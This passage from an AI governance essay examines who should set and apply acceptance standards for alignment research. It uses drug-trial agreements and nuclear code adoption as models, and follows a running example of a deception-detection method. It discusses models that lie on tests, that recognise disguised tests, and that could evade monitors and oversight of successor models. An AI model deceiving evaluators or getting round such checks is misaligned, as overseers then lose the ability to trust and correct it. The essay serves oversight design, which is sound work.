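None of the candidates is well suited to all five jobs, from writing the standard to amending it, so several organisations may have to share them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, consider a similar question about the tests that companies and governments run on AI models. Their paper, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes four arrangements:

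- A safety institute builds the test itself. It is independent and can use classified information, but the work takes up a lot of its resources.
- An institute builds the test with experts it hires. This adds specialist knowledge but takes more coordination.
- An institute or company pays outside groups to build tests on their own. The groups can experiment and repeat each other's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
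- The developer builds the test. It has the expertise and can do the work cheaply, but it has a conflict of interest.

Thurnherr and colleagues refer to nine criteria for choosing among these arrangements but list only eight. Five mainly concern who can build a test: knowledge of the risk, skill with the method, security clearance, access to the model, and money. The other three are urgency, the builder's incentive to prevent harm, and how easily someone else could verify that the test works.

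They apply the criteria in two steps, first identifying who could build the test, then asking which candidates would be fastest and which are independent enough. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, they also ask whether a public body would notice a test that didn't work, and how soon.

For example, they would have safety institutes build a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because building it might require classified information and deep access to the model. They would fund several outside groups to build a test of whether a model helps people misuse unclassified information. They might also require developers to build tests that others can verify.

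### Applying the criteria to alignment research

A standard for the deception method involves almost no classified information, which removes one of the main reasons to have an institute do everything. Writing the standard is also fairly cheap and requires little access to unreleased models. The developer's conflict of interest is a reason not to have it write the standard. Publicly funded outside groups would probably meet the criteria best, with developers contributing tests that others can check.

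That seems sensible for the tests, but the framework fits other parts of an acceptance standard less well. Thurnherr and colleagues are more willing to let a developer with a conflict of interest build a test if a public body could tell when the test fails. When a claim is about a much more capable model, the public body may discover the failure too late.

Their urgency criterion could also backfire, because it assigns an urgent test to whoever can build it fastest. Just before a release, that would usually be the developer, whose conflict of interest is strongest then.

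Considering ability before independence could also exclude the people with the best claim to set the threshold, since people don't need to know how to train a model to have a say in how much risk the public should bear. The order does make sense for building a test, which takes technical skill.

The second step adapts *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein and Gandhi, 2024), which studied nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, public bodies or their appointed auditors tended to do more of the judging where the risk was high and the information sensitive. Drug regulation and nuclear engineering are more detailed examples of how companies, experts and regulators can share the work, though applying their methods to alignment research is an inference.

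### Agreeing on the test before a drug trial

An American drug company runs its own trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether it may sell the drug. The company can ask the agency to agree to the design of an important trial in advance. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) sets out the procedure:

1. The company meets FDA staff to explain how the trial fits into its plans.
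2. Before the trial starts, it submits the full design with specific questions. The design covers who can take part, the dose, the endpoints (the outcomes that will show whether the drug worked) and the statistical analysis.
3. The FDA aims to answer 90% of requests within 45 days, and gives its reasons if it does not agree.
4. Once the trial has begun, neither side can change the agreement alone, unless a senior FDA official identifies a substantial new scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness.

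The FDA's main drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded less than 1% of them. An agreement does not guarantee approval, because the FDA still has to judge the results and the rest of the application. A company can run its trial without one.

A developer and an outside judge could similarly agree, before any agent starts work, on which deception tests count and how far false answers must fall. They would also need a rule about repeated attempts. The FDA expects companies to explain how they will control the overall rate of false positives, and this is even more important when agents try many methods. Suppose agents test 150 useless methods, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is:

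1 − 0.95^150 ≈ 99.95%

To keep that chance below 5%, the standard could allow each method only a 0.03% chance of passing by luck (5% divided by 150). It could instead reserve the final test for one method, which the agents would have to choose before seeing its score.

Agreeing on endpoints works well for drugs partly because a trial can observe the patients the drug is meant to help. Alignment researchers can observe false answers on a test, but not how a future model will behave when its actions have real consequences. The FDA can also keep a drug off the market, whereas no independent evaluator can block a model's release.

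The timing also differs. A 45-day review adds little to a trial that lasts years, but it is more than 22 times as long as the 48 hours Chen and colleagues gave their agents. A developer would therefore need to agree on one procedure for a whole class of methods rather than wait for a separate review of each.

An informal agreement may offer much less protection. UniQure, which is developing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, says the FDA told it in writing that it could base an application on early trials. Fierce Biotech's *UniQure shares crash 40% as FDA rejects early approval path* (2026) reports that the company would compare treated patients with records from people outside the trials. In November 2025 the FDA said it no longer agreed, according to BioSpace's *UniQure plans Q3 submission for Huntington’s gene therapy after FDA reverses course—again* (2026). UniQure (2026) announced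 that by March the agency was strongly recommending a new randomised trial in which some patients would have sham surgery.

The FDA reversed itself again in June and accepted three years of data from the early trials as the basis for an application. Two of the agency's leaders had left in the meantime, according to Fierce Biotech's *UniQure stock surges after FDA U-turn clears path to gene therapy filing*. In the autumn the therapy missed its main endpoint at four years. The FDA still accepted the application for review in November and aims to decide by 1 May 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026).

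Much of this account comes from the company, which describes written advice rather than a special protocol agreement. Still, in about seven months the FDA twice changed its mind about what evidence would be enough. A developer and its outside judge should therefore use a form of agreement that binds their successors. They should also decide in advance what happens if a method passes its first test but then does badly in a longer one.

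### How an engineering code becomes law

In American nuclear engineering, the people who write many of the technical rules have no power to enforce them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for designing, building and inspecting parts of nuclear plants. ASME's committees include manufacturers, insurers, inspectors, plant operators and staff from the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

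The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026) explains that the agency reviews each new edition of the code and makes the parts it accepts legally binding by referring to them in its regulations. Where the agency's experts disagree with the committee, it can add a condition that either requires more than the code does or removes a requirement that research or experience has shown to be needlessly strict. The agency must identify and justify every part it leaves out.

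Between editions, ASME also publishes "code cases", which are alternative ways to meet particular requirements. The NRC lists which code cases plants may use, which they may use with conditions, and which it has not approved.

Alignment researchers could copy much of this. Evaluators, developers, insurers and academics could write a deception test together, and a public body could adopt it on the condition that the developer never holds the questions. The public body would need experts who could find mistakes in the test. UK AISI has some, though it lacks the NRC's power to make rules binding.

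The nuclear system also depends on fairly stable engineering. New editions of the code keep largely the same approach, and inspectors can examine parts of a plant while it is in service. Alignment tests, by contrast, can change within months, and nobody can inspect a future model.

The NRC's process would also be too slow for most alignment tests. ASME issues a new edition every two years, but the NRC did not propose adopting the 2023 edition until February 2026. The NRC has created a faster route for uncontroversial code cases, and the first rule under it took effect four months after publication. Code cases are still a useful model, because a public body could use something similar to replace one broken deception test without reopening the whole standard.

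### The deception method under three arrangements

Take the earlier case in which the deception method scored 46% against a threshold of 50%, three weeks before the next training run.

If the developer holds every role, its staff can test the method within days. A conscientious safety team might reject it, but leadership could grant an exception without anyone outside knowing that a threshold existed.

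In the second arrangement, the developer proposes the criteria months earlier, and an outside evaluator approves them after adding its own held-out test. The evaluator retrains the small model with the agent's code, gets the same 46%, and records a failure. The developer might still use the method, because existing agreements do not give evaluators the final say.

In the third arrangement, a public body sets minimum criteria and a licensed auditor applies them. If the minimum is 50%, the auditor fails the method, and the law could stop the developer from citing it as evidence for release. If political or industry pressure had led to a minimum of 40% instead, the same method would pass, and the developer could advertise that it met the official standard. A careful developer should therefore be free to keep a stricter threshold.

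The delays below are rough estimates. They assume that repeating an experiment and writing a new held-out test takes a small team several weeks.

| | Developer holds every role | Outside evaluator approves and applies | Public minimum with licensed auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The developer | The developer proposes, and the evaluator must approve | The public body, though developers can add stricter rules |
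| Who applies it | The developer's staff | The evaluator | A licensed auditor |
| Who approves the assessor | The developer | The developer, by choosing the evaluator | The public body |
| Who decides whether to use the result | The developer | The developer, unless a contract limits it | The developer, within the law |
| Who amends the standard | The developer | Both, by agreement | The public body, after public notice |
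| Time to set up | Days or weeks | A few months | One to three years |
| Time for each result | Days | Three to eight weeks | Four to ten weeks |
| Most likely failure | A quiet exception when a result falls short | The evaluator gives way to keep its access | An outdated minimum that weak methods can pass |

### Different results need different judges

The best arrangement may also depend on the kind of result. The deception method has a score, so an engineer with the code can check it. According to Anthropic's summary of the August study, automated researchers closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the figure in the study for the agents' winning method is 82%. Someone with the published code could probably resolve this small difference quickly.

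Some scores take more work to check. Chen and colleagues score some benchmarks with fixed rules, others by having a language model grade free-form answers, and the rest by grading transcripts of longer interactions. When a model does the grading, the assessor should also compare a sample of its grades with human ones. Licensed auditors could do most of this without being alignment experts.

Reviewing formal proofs takes a different combination of skills. Suppose an agent proves that a monitor will catch every lie, as long as lying always leaves a certain pattern in the model's internal activity. If the agent writes the proof in a suitable formal language, software can check every step. But that check doesn't show whether real models' lies leave that pattern, or whether the formal definition of a lie matches what people mean by one. Researchers with access to the model's internals would have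 to test the first assumption, and people who understand both the mathematics and the intended use should examine the definition.

Judging a whole body of evidence is even harder. Chen and colleagues warn that their success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 covers only the ten failures they measured, so it does not directly apply to the model's overall alignment. An auditor could confirm all ten results and still lack a good basis for calling the model safe.

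Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually assemble safety assessments themselves, using concepts and structures that people find increasingly unfamiliar. Human researchers would then be like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. AI systems could help them, for example by debating the evidence in front of a human judge, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of this kind can handle pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions.

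Mistakes can also build up over generations, because each generation of agents helps to assess the next. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned model, the chance of at least one such mistake in five generations is:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

A standing panel with members from several fields would be a better judge than a new auditor for each model, because it could review its earlier mistakes and keep track of the total risk across models. A panel that considered only the latest model might accept a 2% risk every time without considering how those risks add up. A public body could set the limit on acceptable risk.

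### When the judges disagree

If an evaluator thinks two deception tests share a flaw and the developer's researchers don't, the standard needs a rule for whose view prevails until they resolve the disagreement. That rule should depend on how much harm a faulty result could do.

Suppose two judges assess 1,000 results, of which 900 are sound and 100 are faulty. Each judge gets one in five wrong, whether the result is sound or faulty, and their mistakes are independent. Accepting a sound result gains 1 unit. The last three columns show the total gain or loss under different penalties for accepting a faulty one.

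| Rule for accepting a result | Sound results accepted | Faulty results accepted | Total if a faulty result costs 1 | Total if it costs 20 | Total if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge accepts | 864 | 36 | 828 | 144 | −35,136 |
| One judge decides alone | 720 | 20 | 700 | 320 | −19,280 |
| Both judges accept | 576 | 4 | 572 | 496 | −3,424 |

When a faulty result would only waste a small experiment, one judge's approval should be enough. If it would do 20 units of harm, it is better to require approval from both judges. At 1,000 units, rejecting everything would do less harm than accepting what both judges approve. At least four such judges would have to agree before acceptance did more good than harm on average, and even four might not be enough if they all had similar training.

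When a developer wants to cite a result as grounds for release, it should therefore bear the burden of proof, and a serious unanswered objection should be enough to stop it. For a small, contained experiment, anyone who objects should have to show why the experiment is dangerous.

Nuclear regulation also puts the burden of proof on the company. Under an earlier version of its rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required anyone proposing an alternative to the code to show either that the alternative was acceptably safe or that following the code would cause unusual difficulty without a worthwhile gain in safety. In drug approval, part of the burden shifts to the FDA once it and the company have agreed on a trial design, because the FDA then needs a substantial scientific reason to withdraw from the agreement.

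Developers deserve some of the same protection against arbitrary changes. But if someone reports a reproducible failure of the deception method, the developer should stop citing the method to justify release while another team investigates.

A developer or evaluator that loses a dispute also needs a way to appeal. A drug company must first try to settle a dispute with the relevant FDA division, and can then appeal to more senior officials, who may consult an outside advisory committee. FDA Law Blog's *What's a Sponsor to Do?* (2021) complained that companies could not formally appeal most disagreements over the design of late-stage trials. They could appeal if the FDA refused a special protocol agreement, so the blog suggested requesting one just to get a refusal they could appeal. An acceptance standard should state which decisions people can appeal, and the people judging appeals should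 have no stake in the release.

An experiment can sometimes settle a dispute faster than an appeal. An evaluator who believes the model recognises both deception tests can predict that it will lie more often when the tests are disguised. Both sides can write down their predictions before running the disguised tests. If the dispute is about a model that doesn't exist yet, there may be no safe experiment that can settle it. The developer would then have to make its case for release without the disputed result, though it could still use the method in contained experiments.
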